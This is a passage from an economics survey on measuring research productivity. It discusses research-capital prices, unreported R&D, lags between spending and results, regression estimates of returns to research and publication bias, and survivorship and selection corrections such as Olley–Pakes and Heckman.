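| 1999–2003 | 0.79 | 0.37 | 18% |

On both estimates, the decline in the price in the 1980s was temporary. On the first, the price fell by about a third in the mid-1980s and had passed its old peak by the end of the century. With the linear approximation, it recovered only to 0.37, a little below the peak. Hall prefers the first estimate because the approximation works badly for firms with large research stocks, and such firms had become common.

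The obsolescence rates are less secure. They assume that investors value both kinds of asset equally and that any apparent shortfall comes from miscounting the research stock. When Hall estimated the rates from firms' productivity instead, she got an average of about −6%, which would mean that research gains value with age, and she does not resolve the contradiction.

A single price also leaves out large differences between firms. Hall, Jaffe and Trajtenberg (2005), in *Market Value and Patent Citations*, found that investors paid more for companies with more patents per research dollar and for companies whose patents were cited more often by later patents. Each extra citation per patent added 3% to a company's market value. γ can therefore change when the mix of firms changes.

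The recovery in γ does not contradict the long fall in research productivity, because an extra dollar of research can earn as much as before even while growth per researcher falls.

### What counts as research spending

Many listed companies leave the entry for research spending blank. Koh and Reeb (2015), in *Missing R&D*, found that 10.5% of these firms had applied for and received patents, 14 times the rate among firms that reported spending nothing. Firms that had left the entry blank became more likely to report research spending after outside events made them change auditor, which suggests that the blank was often an accounting decision.

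A firm with a blank entry for research spending has no measurable research productivity and drops out of the sample. If it later starts to report, its research appears to begin that year. This happened on a large scale in the 1970s, because American companies had no general duty to disclose research spending until about 1972. Hall shows that the number disclosing it rose steeply until 1977. The 150 or so that had reported earlier were mostly firms that wanted investors to know about their research, and IBM was not among them. Studies whose data begin in the 1980s avoid most of this change.

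*Deleting Unreported Innovation* (2021) compares six methods of handling missing data and finds that researchers can bias their results either by dropping firms that don't report or by entering zeros for them. It recommends multiple imputation, which fills each gap several times with plausible values predicted from the firm's other characteristics, then combines the results. *Measuring Innovation Around the World* (Koh, Reeb and colleagues, 2016) finds that studies requiring both US patents and reported research exclude over 90% of the firms in Compustat.

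Fort and colleagues avoided the problem by using payrolls from census data. Their narrow measure is the payroll of a firm's research laboratories, and a broader one adds the payroll of its management and professional offices. Firms with such offices held about 77% of patents throughout the period, so coverage did not shrink as it did in the research surveys. But the broader measure includes the pay of accountants and lawyers as well as engineers.

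Firms may also relabel other spending as research. The United States introduced a tax credit for research in 1981, and the economist Edwin Mansfield, who had collected figures from companies, estimated in a comment on Hall's paper that relabelling alone raised reported research by about 4% a year. Some of this was genuine research that firms had previously had no reason to identify, and some was ordinary spending. In Canada and Sweden, relabelling added 13% to 14% over three or four years, and firms told him that it then tended to stop. Relabelling makes research productivity appear to fall, but a one-off increase of that size is small compared with the growth in effective researchers at listed firms, whose number was doubling about every ten years. Much of the increase also fell within the 1980s, the first decade that Bloom and colleagues use, which limits its effect on comparisons with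 later decades.

Company accounts cover worldwide research, while official surveys cover mostly domestic research, so a foreign takeover can remove research from one source and leave it in the other. Shell Oil, which spent $217 million on research, left Hall's sample when Royal Dutch Shell acquired it in 1985, though this seems to have been mostly an accounting change.

Worldwide research spending should also be divided by a worldwide wage. If a firm with 100 American researchers moves half its budget to a country where equally able people earn a quarter as much, it can employ 250 researchers. Dividing its spending by the American wage still gives 100, which overstates research productivity.

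### The delay between spending and results

Research done this year may not affect sales for several years. Bloom and colleagues compare firms' growth with research in the same decade, but for productivity in the chip industry they use research from five years earlier. If research grows steadily, the choice hardly affects the trend. At 7% growth a year, for example, using research from five years earlier raises research productivity by 40% in every period, so its rate of decline stays the same.

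The delay between research and growth matters when hiring speeds up or slows down. Suppose a firm doubles its researchers from 100 to 200 in 2010 and, five years later, its growth doubles from 5% to 10%. A study that compares growth and research in the same year will find that research productivity halved in 2010 and recovered in 2015, even though researchers were equally effective throughout. If the data end in 2014, the study will show only the fall.

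Firms change their research budgets too gradually for the data to show how long research takes to affect sales. In Hall's sample, research spending had a correlation of 0.99 with its value a year earlier and 0.96 with its value three years earlier, so a regression cannot determine which year's research produced this year's sales. Market value avoids part of the problem because investors respond to research before its results arrive, but it relies on investors predicting those results correctly.

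### Checks for each outcome

| Outcome | Main contaminant | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | Mergers and swings in demand | End a firm's record where its figures jump, and compare it with others in its industry |
| Employment | Outsourcing and labour-saving machinery | See whether sales fell too |
| Sales per worker | Outsourcing and rising markups | Count bought-in goods and services as inputs |
| Total factor productivity | Prices that differ from the industry average | Use physical quantities where they exist |
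| Market value | Interest rates and general swings in share prices | Subtract the change in the whole market |

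## Estimating the return to research by regression

Economists estimate how much research adds to a firm's output by regression, comparing firms that do more research with firms that do less while allowing for other differences between them. The regression gives the research elasticity, η, from which they calculate the marginal return.

### The knowledge production function

Most of these regressions follow an article that Zvi Griliches published in 1979. His knowledge production function treats research as a form of capital, which a firm builds up and uses alongside its workers and machines:

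log Y = η log K + b log L + c log C + firm effect + time effect + error

Y is output, K is the research stock, L is labour and C is the firm's buildings and machinery. If Y is sales, purchased materials must also be on the right-hand side. Because the variables are in logarithms, the coefficients are elasticities. The firm effect is a constant for each firm and covers lasting advantages such as capable managers. The time effect is a constant for each year and covers anything that affects all firms, such as a recession.

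No company reports its research stock, so economists build it year by year:

next year's stock = this year's research spending + (1 − obsolescence rate) × this year's stock

Economists also need a starting value for each firm's knowledge stock, because most firms did research before the data begin. They usually divide the first year's research spending by the sum of the obsolescence rate and the growth rate of that spending. Suppose a firm spends $20 million, its research spending grows by 5% a year and its knowledge loses 15% of its value each year. Its starting stock is $20 million divided by 0.20, or $100 million. Over the year the stock loses $15 million and gains $20 million, so it grows by 5%, the same rate as spending.

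Griliches settled on the usual 15% depreciation rate in his early work, but the choice hardly affects η. At 30%, the firm's starting stock would be $57 million instead of $100 million, though it would still grow by 5% a year, and a firm with twice the research would still have about twice the stock.

The choice of obsolescence rate greatly affects the marginal return because it changes the size of the stock. If the firm has sales of $1,000 million and η is 0.03, an extra dollar of stock adds 30 cents of output a year at the lower rate and 52.5 cents at the higher one. After subtracting obsolescence, these gross returns become net returns of 15% and 22.5%.

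Some economists avoid building a stock by estimating the return directly. They regress the growth of output on research spending as a share of output, which treats all of that spending as an addition to knowledge. But $15 million of the firm's $20 million only replaces what has become obsolete. If the true gross return is 30%, the $5 million increase in the stock adds $1.5 million to output. Dividing that by the full $20 million gives a return of 7.5%, a quarter of the true figure. Hall, Jacques Mairesse and Pierre Mohnen (2010) derive this error in a survey of the field and remark that others seem not to have noticed it.

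### Separating cause from coincidence

If well-managed firms both sell more and spend more on research, the effect of research estimated by comparing firms will include the effect of good management. Including firm effects solves this problem, because η then depends only on how each firm changes over time. But research budgets change very gradually. In Hall's American data, the variance of research growth within firms was about 4% of the variance in the level of research. With so little variation, errors in the data matter more and tend to pull η towards zero. According to Hall, Mairesse and Mohnen, estimates based on changes within firms are generally lower than those based on differences between firms, and many are statistically indistinguishable from zero. Some of the changes within firms also come from mergers. Griliches and Mairesse found that the elasticity within firms dropped sharply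 when they left out companies that had merged.

Firm effects do not correct for changes in a firm's fortunes over time. A pump maker that wins a large contract may spend some of the money on engineers, so that higher sales lead to more research rather than the reverse. Relating output to the previous year's research partly guards against this. An instrument, something that changes a firm's research but affects its output only through that research, is a stronger safeguard.

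Lashkari and Pearce, in *The Anatomy of the U.S. Manufacturing Productivity Slowdown*, use each firm's own past as an instrument for its current research. A firm's research in the early 1990s cannot be a response to an unexpected contract in 2005, but it helps to predict the firm's research in 2005. They can therefore use only the part of current research that the past predicts. This works badly if the past predicts too little. A firm's research follows something close to a random walk, so its past level predicts its next change poorly. Lashkari and Pearce therefore estimate equations for changes and levels jointly, which usually gives more precise results than estimating changes alone.

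Labour and materials also respond to events that economists cannot observe. If a factory's machines start running better, its managers will order more steel within weeks, but they cannot build a second factory that quickly. Economists can therefore use a control function to infer the factory's hidden productivity from its purchases of materials. Ando and colleagues use one to estimate how much labour, capital and materials contribute to output, and then relate the output these inputs do not explain, total factor productivity, to research. This corrects the coefficients on the other inputs, but does not rule out that productive firms choose to do more research.

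### The usual estimates, and the missing ones

The elasticities that Hall, Mairesse and Mohnen collected range from 0.01 to 0.25 and centre on about 0.08. At an elasticity of 0.08, doubling the research stock raises output by 5.7%. The marginal returns are mostly between 20% and 30%, though some reach 75%. Government-funded research generally shows lower returns than research that firms fund themselves. The three economists warn that the return is not a scientific constant, since it depends on what competitors do and on events that nobody could predict when the firm chose its projects.

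Published estimates may also be unrepresentative. An economist who finds that research has no effect, or a negative one, may suspect a mistake and try another specification, and journals may prefer papers with clearer results. Tests for this selection compare precise estimates with imprecise ones. Precise estimates should lie close to the true value, and imprecise ones should scatter on both sides of it. If low estimates go unpublished, the remaining imprecise ones will be too high on average.

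Ugur, Trushin and colleagues (2015), in *R&D and productivity in OECD firms and industries*, looked for this pattern in 1,258 estimates from 65 studies. They found it in both the elasticities and the directly estimated returns, and by the usual convention it was substantial but not severe. Møen and Thorsen, in *Publication bias in the returns to R&D literature*, calculated that 26% of the results in a complete literature were missing. A third analysis, *Rate of Return to Investment in R&D* (2023), which the consultancy Frontier Economics wrote for the British government, added studies published since 2013.

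| Source | Elasticity | Marginal return |
|---|---|---|
| Hall, Mairesse and Mohnen, no correction | about 0.08 | mostly 20–30% |
| Møen and Thorsen, corrected | n/a | 13.8% (18.2% before correction) |
| Ugur and colleagues, corrected | 0.079 between firms, 0.057 over time | 11.7% |
| Frontier Economics, corrected | 0.07 | 14% |

The corrected elasticities are close to the centre of the older range, but the returns are about half the usual figure. A gross return of 11.7% is hard to believe, because research supposedly loses 15% of its value a year to obsolescence, so the average firm would be losing money on its last dollar of research. Ugur and colleagues doubt that such estimates measure what they should, and Møen and Thorsen suggest that publication bias has hidden a need to revise the standard model. But much of the shortfall may come from the direct method, which produced most of these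 returns and counts replacement spending as new knowledge. If research grows by 10% a year and loses 15% to obsolescence, the true return is 2.5 times the estimate, or 29% instead of 11.7%.

Frontier Economics also concludes that average returns have not changed over the past four decades. It compared studies of different countries and firms, whose estimates of the return range from −55% to 231%, so the comparison could miss even a fairly large trend. Detecting a trend requires applying one method to the same population throughout the period.

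### Rising elasticities in census data

Ando and colleagues regressed each factory's productivity on its owner's research in the previous year, using about 670,000 annual observations of American factories from 1976 to 2018. Their main regressions include time effects and a constant for each narrowly defined industry, so they compare firms in the same line of business.

| | 1977–91 | 1992–99 | 2000–07 | 2008–18 |
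|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity, comparing firms within industries | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.013 | 0.019 |
| Elasticity, with firm effects | 0.000 | 0.003 | 0.007 | 0.011 |
| Gross marginal return at 15% obsolescence | 8.8% | 5.8% | 21.6% | 23.5% |
| Estimated obsolescence rate | 12% | 8% | 24% | 32% |

In the first period, a firm with twice as much research as a similar competitor was 0.7% more productive, and in the last period it was 1.3% more productive. These elasticities are well below the usual 0.08, partly because the census includes many small firms. The elasticity was close to zero at firms with fewer than 100 employees, while at the firm with the largest sales in each industry it was about twice that of other firms. Regressions with firm effects also show the upward trend, although they detect no effect of research in the first period.

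To check that research drove productivity and not the reverse, Ando and colleagues used changes in the federal tax credit for research as an instrument. A 1% rise in the after-tax price of research went with a 1.4% fall in the amount firms did. The resulting elasticities, which rise from 0.010 to 0.019, are almost identical to the originals. This similarity offers only limited reassurance, because they predicted each firm's research from its tax credit and a constant for that firm, then left firm effects out of the second regression. Most of the differences in predicted research are therefore lasting differences between firms, which have little to do with taxes.

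An elasticity can rise just because firms do more research relative to their size, so the stronger claim is that the marginal return more than doubled. The estimate more than doubled whether the economists assumed an obsolescence rate of 10%, 15% or 30%.

But the return rose abruptly, nearly quadrupling between the 1990s and the 2000s. Dividing the returns by the matching elasticities shows that the typical firm produced about $6 of output for each dollar of research stock in the 1990s and about $15 in the 2000s. This increase is strange because, according to Ando and colleagues, manufacturers were spending more on research relative to their size during this period. A change in which firms answered the survey could explain it, even though the economists reweighted the answers by industry and size. The trend in the elasticity is therefore more reliable than the trend in the return.

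Ando and colleagues explain the higher return by elimination. A firm should add to its research stock until the last dollar earns just enough to cover the yearly cost of holding it, which is interest plus obsolescence. Three changes should have lowered this required return. Real interest rates on ten-year government bonds fell from 6.9% in 1982 to 1.2% in 2018, tax treatment became more generous, and scientists' and engineers' pay fell by about 5% relative to other workers' between 1988 and 2018. The economists also found no sign that adjusting research budgets had become more costly or that employers had gained power over researchers' pay. That leaves obsolescence, which they estimated separately from how firms respond to their rivals' research. It rose by 19 percentage points, so they suggest that the net return may have stayed the same.

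Their own figures only partly support this explanation. They compare the rise in obsolescence with returns that assume a fixed obsolescence rate, but faster obsolescence also makes the stock smaller and the gross return on each dollar of it larger. Applying the estimated rate for each period gives a gross return of about 7.5% in the first period and about 51% in the last, so the net return rises from roughly −5% to 20%. Obsolescence would then account for less than half of the increase in the gross return, though this share could be different because the estimated rates have standard errors of up to 7.5 points.

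In the July 2025 version of their study, Ando and colleagues argue that faster obsolescence also explains why more effective research has not produced faster growth, because it slows the build-up of firms' research stocks. But with elasticities this small, the direct effect is slight. If obsolescence doubled from 15% to 30% while research spending kept growing by 5% a year, a firm's stock would end up 43% smaller than otherwise. At an elasticity of 0.019, that would cause a one-time drop in output of only about 1%.

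### A weaker effect among listed manufacturers

Lashkari and Pearce reach the opposite conclusion with data on listed manufacturers and their industries from 1987 to 2022. Output per hour in American manufacturing grew by about 3.5% a year until 2007 and hardly at all from 2010. Productivity growth slowed at both large and small firms, in fast-growing industries and in others, even though research rose relative to both output and employment. The most productive firms in each industry were an exception, but they were too small to affect the total much.

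Lashkari and Pearce divide the years into four-year periods and relate a firm's productivity in one period to its research and productivity in the period before. The years after 2007 contain too few periods for a separate estimate, so Lashkari and Pearce compare the coefficient on research for 1987–2006 with the coefficient for the whole span. When they measure productivity by sales per worker and leave out time effects, the coefficient falls from 0.103 to 0.066. When they include time effects, both coefficients are close to zero and the difference between them is smaller.

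The fall from 0.103 to 0.066 is therefore weak evidence about research. After 2007, productivity stalled across most of manufacturing while research kept growing. A regression without time effects would show a weaker association between the two whatever caused the stall, even if the cause was weak demand after the financial crisis.

The evidence for whole industries is stronger. The coefficient falls by between a third and a half, with or without time effects and on every measure of productivity Lashkari and Pearce tried. Because time effects remove any slump that hits all of manufacturing equally, such a slump cannot explain the decline. The industry estimates also include the effects that firms in the same industry have on each other. However, Lashkari and Pearce count only the research spending of each industry's listed firms. They also acknowledge that their estimates cannot show whether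 research became less effective or firms moved into work whose results productivity statistics measure poorly.

Because the regressions include past productivity, the coefficient measures only what research adds in the following four years. Some of that gain persists into later periods, so the long-run effect equals the coefficient divided by one minus the persistence of productivity. A coefficient of 0.103 with a persistence of 0.5 implies a long-run effect of about 0.21, and so does a coefficient of 0.066 with a persistence of 0.68. If productivity became more persistent, the coefficient could fall without any change in the long-run effect. For the same reason, these coefficients are not comparable with Ando and colleagues' elasticities.

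The use of listed firms does not by itself explain the disagreement. When Ando and colleagues repeated their analysis on listed companies, with firm and time effects, the elasticity still rose, from 0.070 in the first period to 0.089 in the last. But they included only the roughly 200 companies that survived long enough to report in both 1976 and 2018. Fort and colleagues, using patents as the outcome, also found a flat or rising elasticity. Most of the firm-level evidence therefore points to a steady or rising elasticity once the regression includes time effects.

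### How a steady elasticity can go with a falling ratio

A steady elasticity is compatible with the steep fall in research productivity that Bloom and colleagues found. Suppose η is 0.05 and a firm's research stock grows by 7% a year. Research then adds 0.05 times 7%, or 0.35%, to the firm's output every year, even though the number of researchers doubles about every ten years.

| | Start | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 30 years |
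|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective researchers | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 |
| Research elasticity | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Growth from research, per year | 0.35% | 0.35% | 0.35% | 0.35% |
| Growth per 100 researchers, percentage points | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.04 |

Growth per researcher halves each decade while the elasticity stays constant. Economists using the same accounts will therefore report a steep decline if they compute the ratio and stability if they run the regression.

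This happens because the two approaches define constant effectiveness differently. The ratio uses the standard of Romer's model, in which a fixed team can sustain growth. In the knowledge production function, a fixed team eventually only replaces knowledge that has become obsolete, and the firm's growth from research stops. The function therefore assumes what Bloom and colleagues set out to test, that steady growth requires more and more research, so a constant η is not evidence for Romer's model.

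A constant η also cannot explain the whole decline among listed firms, because part of the decline came from slower sales growth. If η is constant, sales growth must have slowed because research stocks grew more slowly or because of something other than the firms' own research.

η is a poor estimate of the feedback parameter r, even though both compare the growth of output with the growth of research. The naive r of 1.5 for listed firms' sales over three decades is about twenty times the usual η. The naive method attributes all of a firm's growth to its research, whereas the regression measures only the advantage of firms that do more research over firms that do less. The regression therefore leaves out whatever all firms gain together, including ideas they pick up from one another.

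### Difficulty that all firms share

Time effects make the regression more reliable as a measure of a firm's own return, but they also hide any difficulty that all firms share. Suppose that by 2015 every firm needs twice as much research as in 1985 to learn the same amount. A firm's useful research stock is then half of its measured stock, K, and in logarithms:

η log (K/2) = η log K − η log 2

The last term is the same for every firm, so it becomes part of the time effect for 2015. With η at 0.05, each firm's output is about 3.5% lower than it would have been, but the estimate of η is still 0.05. The estimate would also be 0.05 if research had become ten times as hard.

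The rising elasticity in the census data therefore means that firms with more research have pulled further ahead of similar firms with less, but ideas could still have become harder for all firms to find. The time effects cannot show whether this happened, because they also include recessions, errors in price indices and every other influence that firms have in common.

Anne Marie Knott, who studies business strategy, offers another explanation for disappointing research. She estimates a separate elasticity for each firm instead of a single one for all firms, and claims that firms have become worse at research. Either this or harder ideas could lower the average elasticity. But if harder ideas reduce the payoff from extra research everywhere, elasticities should fall even at well-run firms, which need not happen if the cause is poor management.

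Such a comparison requires reliable estimates for individual companies, but each company has only a few decades of accounts, and its research spending rises smoothly for most of that time. The estimates are therefore bound to be noisy, and the companies with the highest elasticities in any period rank there partly by luck. The more companies a database contains, the higher its top estimate is likely to be, even if no company has improved.

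## Testing for survivorship and selection on growth

Luck also affects which companies enter the data and how long they stay. A company that has had a good decade is more likely to list its shares, avoid bankruptcy and meet the conditions economists set for their samples. Part of its growth is therefore due to luck, and when that luck ends, its research seems to have become less productive.

### Four filters

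Of the firms that do research, a study like that of Bloom and colleagues includes only those that pass four filters. Each filter can bias the estimated level of research productivity, its estimated trend, or both.

| Filter | Effect on the level | Effect on the trend |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that die are missing | Too high | Hides a fall if failure becomes more common, exaggerates it if failure becomes rarer |
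| Firms appear only once they list their shares | Too high in the first decade | Exaggerates the fall |
| Economists drop decades of negative growth | Too high | Either direction, depending on when firms shrink |
| Firms must last several decades | Either direction | Exaggerates the fall if growth slows with age, hides it if firms in decline drop out |

Suppose ten firms each have sales of 100 and the same number of researchers. Over a decade, three go out of business and the other seven reach sales of 150. The survivors grew by 50%, but the total sales of the original ten rose by only 5%, from 1,000 to 1,050. A study of only the survivors would make research look ten times as productive as it was.

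The study's estimate of the trend can still be right. If three firms in ten also die in the next decade, the study overstates growth by the same factor in both decades. But if four die and the other six reach 150, the group as a whole shrinks by 10% while the survivors again grow by 50%, so the study finds no change in growth.

Listing creates a problem because companies often go public when they are growing unusually fast. Suppose a firm lists during a spurt of 12% annual growth, then slows to 5% and doubles its researchers from 100 to 200. Growth per 100 researchers falls from 12 percentage points to 2.5, a factor of 4.8. The extra researchers account for a factor of 2, and the end of the spurt accounts for the remaining factor of 2.4. If the accounts also covered the decade before the spurt, when the firm had 100 researchers, and it had grown 5% a year then too, the fall over the whole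 period would be only twofold.

Spurts of growth are likely to fade because a firm's growth in one year poorly predicts its growth in the next. Hall (1987), in *The Relationship between Firm Size and Firm Growth in the U.S. Manufacturing Sector*, found that the annual growth rates of listed manufacturers were largely uncorrelated over time. Firms that enter the data because of recent fast growth will therefore tend to slow down, whatever happens to their research. Restricting a study to listed firms can also reverse a trend. Fort and colleagues found that patents per research dollar fell among listed firms but rose among all American firms.

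The rule against negative growth overstates growth more when a firm's record is short. Suppose a group of firms has a true growth rate of 5% a year, and luck adds or subtracts an amount with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points each year. Over ten years the luck mostly averages out, and the firms with positive average growth seem to grow by about 7% a year. Over three years, the minimum that Bloom and colleagues accept, it averages out much less, and they seem to grow by about 11%. A firm that listed in the late 1980s might have three growth rates for that decade and ten for the next. The rule alone would make the growth of such firms appear to fall by about a third. The rule has the opposite effect at the end of the data, because the last period, 2010 to 2015, contains at most six growth rates.

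The last filter removes young firms as well as failed ones. Every firm in the four-decade sample was already in the data in the 1980s, so the sample aged by about thirty years between the first period and the last. If firms slow down as they age, that slowdown will appear in the results as an effect of the passage of time.

Leaving out young firms can also change the estimated research elasticity, though the evidence differs by country. *Productivity Implications of R&D, Innovation, and Capital Accumulation for Incumbents and Entrants* (Masso and Tiwari, 2022) found the same elasticity in Estonia for firms up to eight years old as for older ones. Earlier studies reviewed in the paper found that young firms in Germany and Spain gained more from research than older ones. Gains also varied more among young firms in Germany, and research was riskier for young firms in Spain. In those two countries,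 a sample of long-lived firms would probably understate both the average gain and the risk.

### How the filters affect the listed-firm estimate

Of the listed firms that reported research, 11% remain in the two-decade sales sample, 3% in the three-decade sample and 1% in the four-decade sample.

The survivors in the three-decade sample were exceptional companies whose sales grew by about 10% a year. In an economy growing by 3% a year, a company that kept this up for thirty years would become seven times as large relative to the economy. Most such companies have to slow down eventually, even if their research stays equally effective.

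The results for different time spans give some idea of how the firms' growth slowed. Dividing the fall in research productivity by the rise in effective researchers, both expressed as factors, gives the factor by which the firms' own growth declined.

| Outcome | Over 2 decades | Over 3 decades | Over 4 decades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| Market value | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Employment | 1.3 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
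| Sales per worker | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.4 |

Most of the slowdown in sales growth already appears in the shortest comparison, as it would if each firm had one spurt that faded. If growth had halved every decade, the first row would read 2, 4 and 8. The rows for market value and sales per worker also level off, while employment follows no clear pattern. But the longevity filter could produce the same numbers. A firm had to keep growing in every decade to enter the four-decade sample, so companies whose growth collapsed are missing from it. The samples contain different firms, so these averages cannot separate the two explanations.

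In the three-decade sales sample, growth fell by a factor of 2.4, the same as in the invented example. If fading spurts caused all of that decline, only the 3.8-fold rise in researchers would count toward the fall in research productivity. Research productivity would then have fallen by 6.7% a year instead of 11.1%, and r would be 1.5, the naive estimate, instead of 0.9.

### Results under altered rules

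Bloom and colleagues tested their sample rules by changing them one at a time. The table gives the results for sales over three decades. The last column is the difference between the two before it and shows the annual rate at which the firms' own growth was declining.

| Rule | Firms | Growth in researchers, per year | Fall in research productivity, per year | Decline in firms' growth rate, per year |
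|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 469 | 6.7% | 11.1% | 4.4% |
| Count growth below 1% as 1% | 986 | 4.1% | 10.3% | 6.2% |
| Also cap an equal number of the highest growth rates | 986 | 4.1% | 8.9% | 4.8% |
| Keep only firms whose research rose | 356 | 8.1% | 12.3% | 4.2% |
| Drop firms with a decline in any decade | 367 | 8.6% | 14.4% | 5.8% |
| Use median instead of mean annual growth | 586 | 6.6% | 9.2% | 2.6% |

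The rule on positive growth had removed over half of the firms whose records were otherwise long enough. Restoring these slow growers barely slowed the decline in research productivity. Firms in the larger sample hired researchers more slowly, but their growth also faded faster, and the two differences nearly cancelled out. The rule therefore did not create the decline.

The size of the decline in this test is less certain, because the 1% floor is arbitrary. A firm whose growth goes from 8% a year to −5% counts as having slowed from 8% to 1%, a factor of 8. With a floor of 0.5%, the factor would be 16. No floor is correct, because a ratio of growth to researchers makes little sense for a shrinking firm.

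Tightening the rule to drop firms with any decline gave the steepest fall in research productivity. The remaining firms also expanded their research fastest, at 8.6% a year. Research budgets tend to follow sales, so firms that never shrank also kept hiring researchers. Their growth per researcher therefore falls faster, even if their growth holds up.

Very high growth rates in a few years can exaggerate the decline too. Suppose a newly listed company's sales jump from $1 million to $10 million and drop back to $1 million a year later. Its ordinary growth rates are 900% and −90%, which average 405% a year for a company that ended where it began. Bounded growth rates avoid this by dividing the change in sales by the average of the old and new figures:

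bounded growth rate = (new sales − old sales) / ((new sales + old sales) / 2)

The result always lies between −200% and 200%. For this company the two rates are 164% and −164%, which average zero.

Two of the variants in the table also reduce the influence of extreme growth. Capping the highest growth rates lowered the annual fall in research productivity from 10.3% to 8.9%, and using median annual growth gave 9.2%, against 11.1% in the baseline. A few exceptional years therefore seem to explain part of the slowdown in the baseline. If capping growth rates lowered the fall to 6.7% a year, the rate at which the number of researchers grew in the baseline, the firms' growth would not have slowed, and the rise in research would explain the entire decline.

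In the census data, which include firms before they list and firms that never do, research productivity fell by 7.8% a year, more slowly than at listed firms. We would expect this if studying only listed firms exaggerates the fall, although the census data differ from company accounts in other ways too. The census data also omit some young firms. According to the appendix by Bloom and colleagues, the research survey goes to firms that the Census Bureau already believes do research, such as those with patents, and to a random sample of others. A new company may therefore do research for years before it appears in the data.

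Together, these checks make it very unlikely that the decline comes only from dropping shrinking decades or from a few extreme growth rates. But none of them adds back firms that went out of business. A company that listed in 1991 and went bankrupt in 1998 has no second decade to compare with its first, regardless of how slow growth is treated. In the census data, a manufacturer that opened in 1993 and closed in 2001 never appears, because it opened and closed between two of the censuses used.

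The missing firms probably do not explain the decline either. They could explain it only if research productivity had been rising at failing companies, which is hard to reconcile with their failure. Their absence matters more for estimating the level of research productivity, such as what a typical dollar of research earns when the spending of companies that later went bankrupt is included.

### The survival correction of Olley and Pakes

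Omitting failed firms from a regression can make research look less useful than it is. Suppose firms with large research stocks are truly 8% more productive than firms with small ones. Each year luck lowers a firm's productivity by 10%, raises it by 10% or leaves it unchanged, with equal probability. Firms with large stocks survive a bad year because they have more new products on the way, while firms with small stocks close. Average luck among survivors is then +5% for small-stock firms and zero for large-stock firms, so the advantage of a large research stock appears to be only 3%.

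The same problem affects estimates of the value of buildings and machinery. Olley and Pakes (1996), in *The Dynamics of Productivity in the Telecommunications Equipment Industry*, developed a correction for it while studying how American manufacturers of telephone equipment responded to deregulation. It has three steps:

1. Estimate the contribution of labour with a control function that infers each firm's hidden productivity from its investment, capital and age.
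2. Estimate each firm's probability of surviving to the next period from its investment, capital and age. This step requires data on firms that later closed.
3. Estimate the contribution of capital among the survivors, allowing for each firm's earlier productivity and its survival probability.

The equation in the third step is:

log Y − b log L = c log C + g(earlier productivity, survival probability) + surprise

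The function g can take any smooth shape. It includes the survival probability because a firm that survived despite being likely to close must have had good luck, which a firm almost certain to survive didn't need. Once the equation accounts for this, the remaining surprise should be unrelated to the capital the firm had already installed. To study research, an economist can add the research stock to all three steps and treat it like capital.

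The method fails if investment is a poor guide to productivity. A productive start-up that cannot borrow may invest very little, and its productivity will then be underestimated in the first step. Zero investment in a given year is also little guide to a firm's productivity, and the standard version leaves out firms with none, which introduces another source of selection.

Olley and Pakes report that their method gave "markedly different and more plausible" estimates than the usual regressions. The method corrects for both closures and the tendency of productive firms to use more inputs, so not all of the difference is due to survival.

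### Heckman's two-step method

The economist James Heckman devised a more general correction that works whatever the reason a firm is missing. The first step is a regression that predicts whether each firm stays in the data. The second is the ordinary output regression with an extra term for the luck that a firm probably needed to stay.

If z is the firm's predicted score in the first step, and luck follows a bell curve, the term is:

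correction = φ(z) / Φ(z)

Φ(z) is the probability that the firm stays in the data, and φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z. For a firm with a 95% chance of staying, the correction is 0.11, meaning its luck was on average 0.11 standard deviations above the mean. For a firm with a 50% chance, the correction is 0.80. The second regression estimates how much of this luck also raised output and removes that part from the estimated effect of research.

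The method requires the starting characteristics of the firms that left, and a variable that affects whether a firm stays in the data but has no direct effect on its output. If a statistical office replaces some firms at random, for example, being due for replacement would qualify. Without such a variable, the correction is only a nonlinear function of characteristics that may already be in the output regression. The economist can then separate the effect of research from the effect of staying in the data only by assuming that luck is normally distributed.

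### How much the corrections change

The clearest evidence on research comes from the Netherlands. Bartelsman, van Leeuwen and colleagues (1996), in *R&D and productivity growth*, linked surveys of Dutch manufacturers from 1985, 1989 and 1993. To measure changes within firms, they needed data on each firm from two consecutive surveys. Of the 382 firms in the 1985 survey, 209 were also in the 1989 survey, and of the 436 firms in the 1989 survey, only 159 were also in the 1993 survey. Some of the missing firms had merged or closed, and the survey had replaced others, mostly small ones. Firms that did more research relative to their output were less likely to leave the sample.

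Bartelsman and colleagues modelled a firm's chance of staying as a function of its initial research intensity and estimated this equation jointly with the output equation instead of in two steps. In the table, value added is output minus purchased materials.

| | Uncorrected | Corrected for selection |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity, gross output | 0.051 | 0.061 |
| Elasticity, value added | 0.179 | 0.226 |
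| Marginal return, gross output | 3.0% | 12.4% |
| Marginal return, value added | 19.2% | 31.4% |

All four estimates rose, as expected if research helps firms survive bad luck. The elasticities rose by about a fifth and a quarter, which is within the margin of error. The return measured by gross output quadrupled, but from a figure indistinguishable from zero, and both estimates have standard errors of 5 to 6 percentage points. Noisy results were a larger problem than selection. When Bartelsman and colleagues gave less weight to the firms with the noisiest results, the elasticity for value added fell from 0.179 to 0.070.

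The correction has a common weakness of Heckman's method. Initial research intensity, which predicts whether a firm stays in the sample, is closely related to the research measure in the output equation, so the result depends heavily on the assumption that the errors are normally distributed. The model also treats firms that go bankrupt the same as firms that are routinely replaced in the survey.

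The Dutch data also show how selection could distort a trend. The uncorrected elasticity for gross output fell from 0.074 in 1985–89 to 0.028 in 1989–93, and selection seems to have been worse in the second period. If missing firms biased the estimate downward more in that period, some of the fall is not real. Bartelsman and colleagues report corrected results only for the two periods combined, so how much of the fall is due to selection is unknown.

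Correcting for firm exit barely changes other results. Hall found weak evidence that growth depended on size among smaller listed manufacturers, and no such evidence among larger ones, both before and after she corrected for firms that had left the data. A correction therefore matters most when the characteristic being studied, such as research, strongly affects which firms remain.

Griliches and Mairesse argue in *Production Functions* that economists trying to separate cause from coincidence have turned to "thinner and thinner slices of data", which makes other errors worse. One example is comparing each firm only with its own past, which leaves out firms without repeated observations, including many of the Dutch firms.

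### Bounds and entry cohorts

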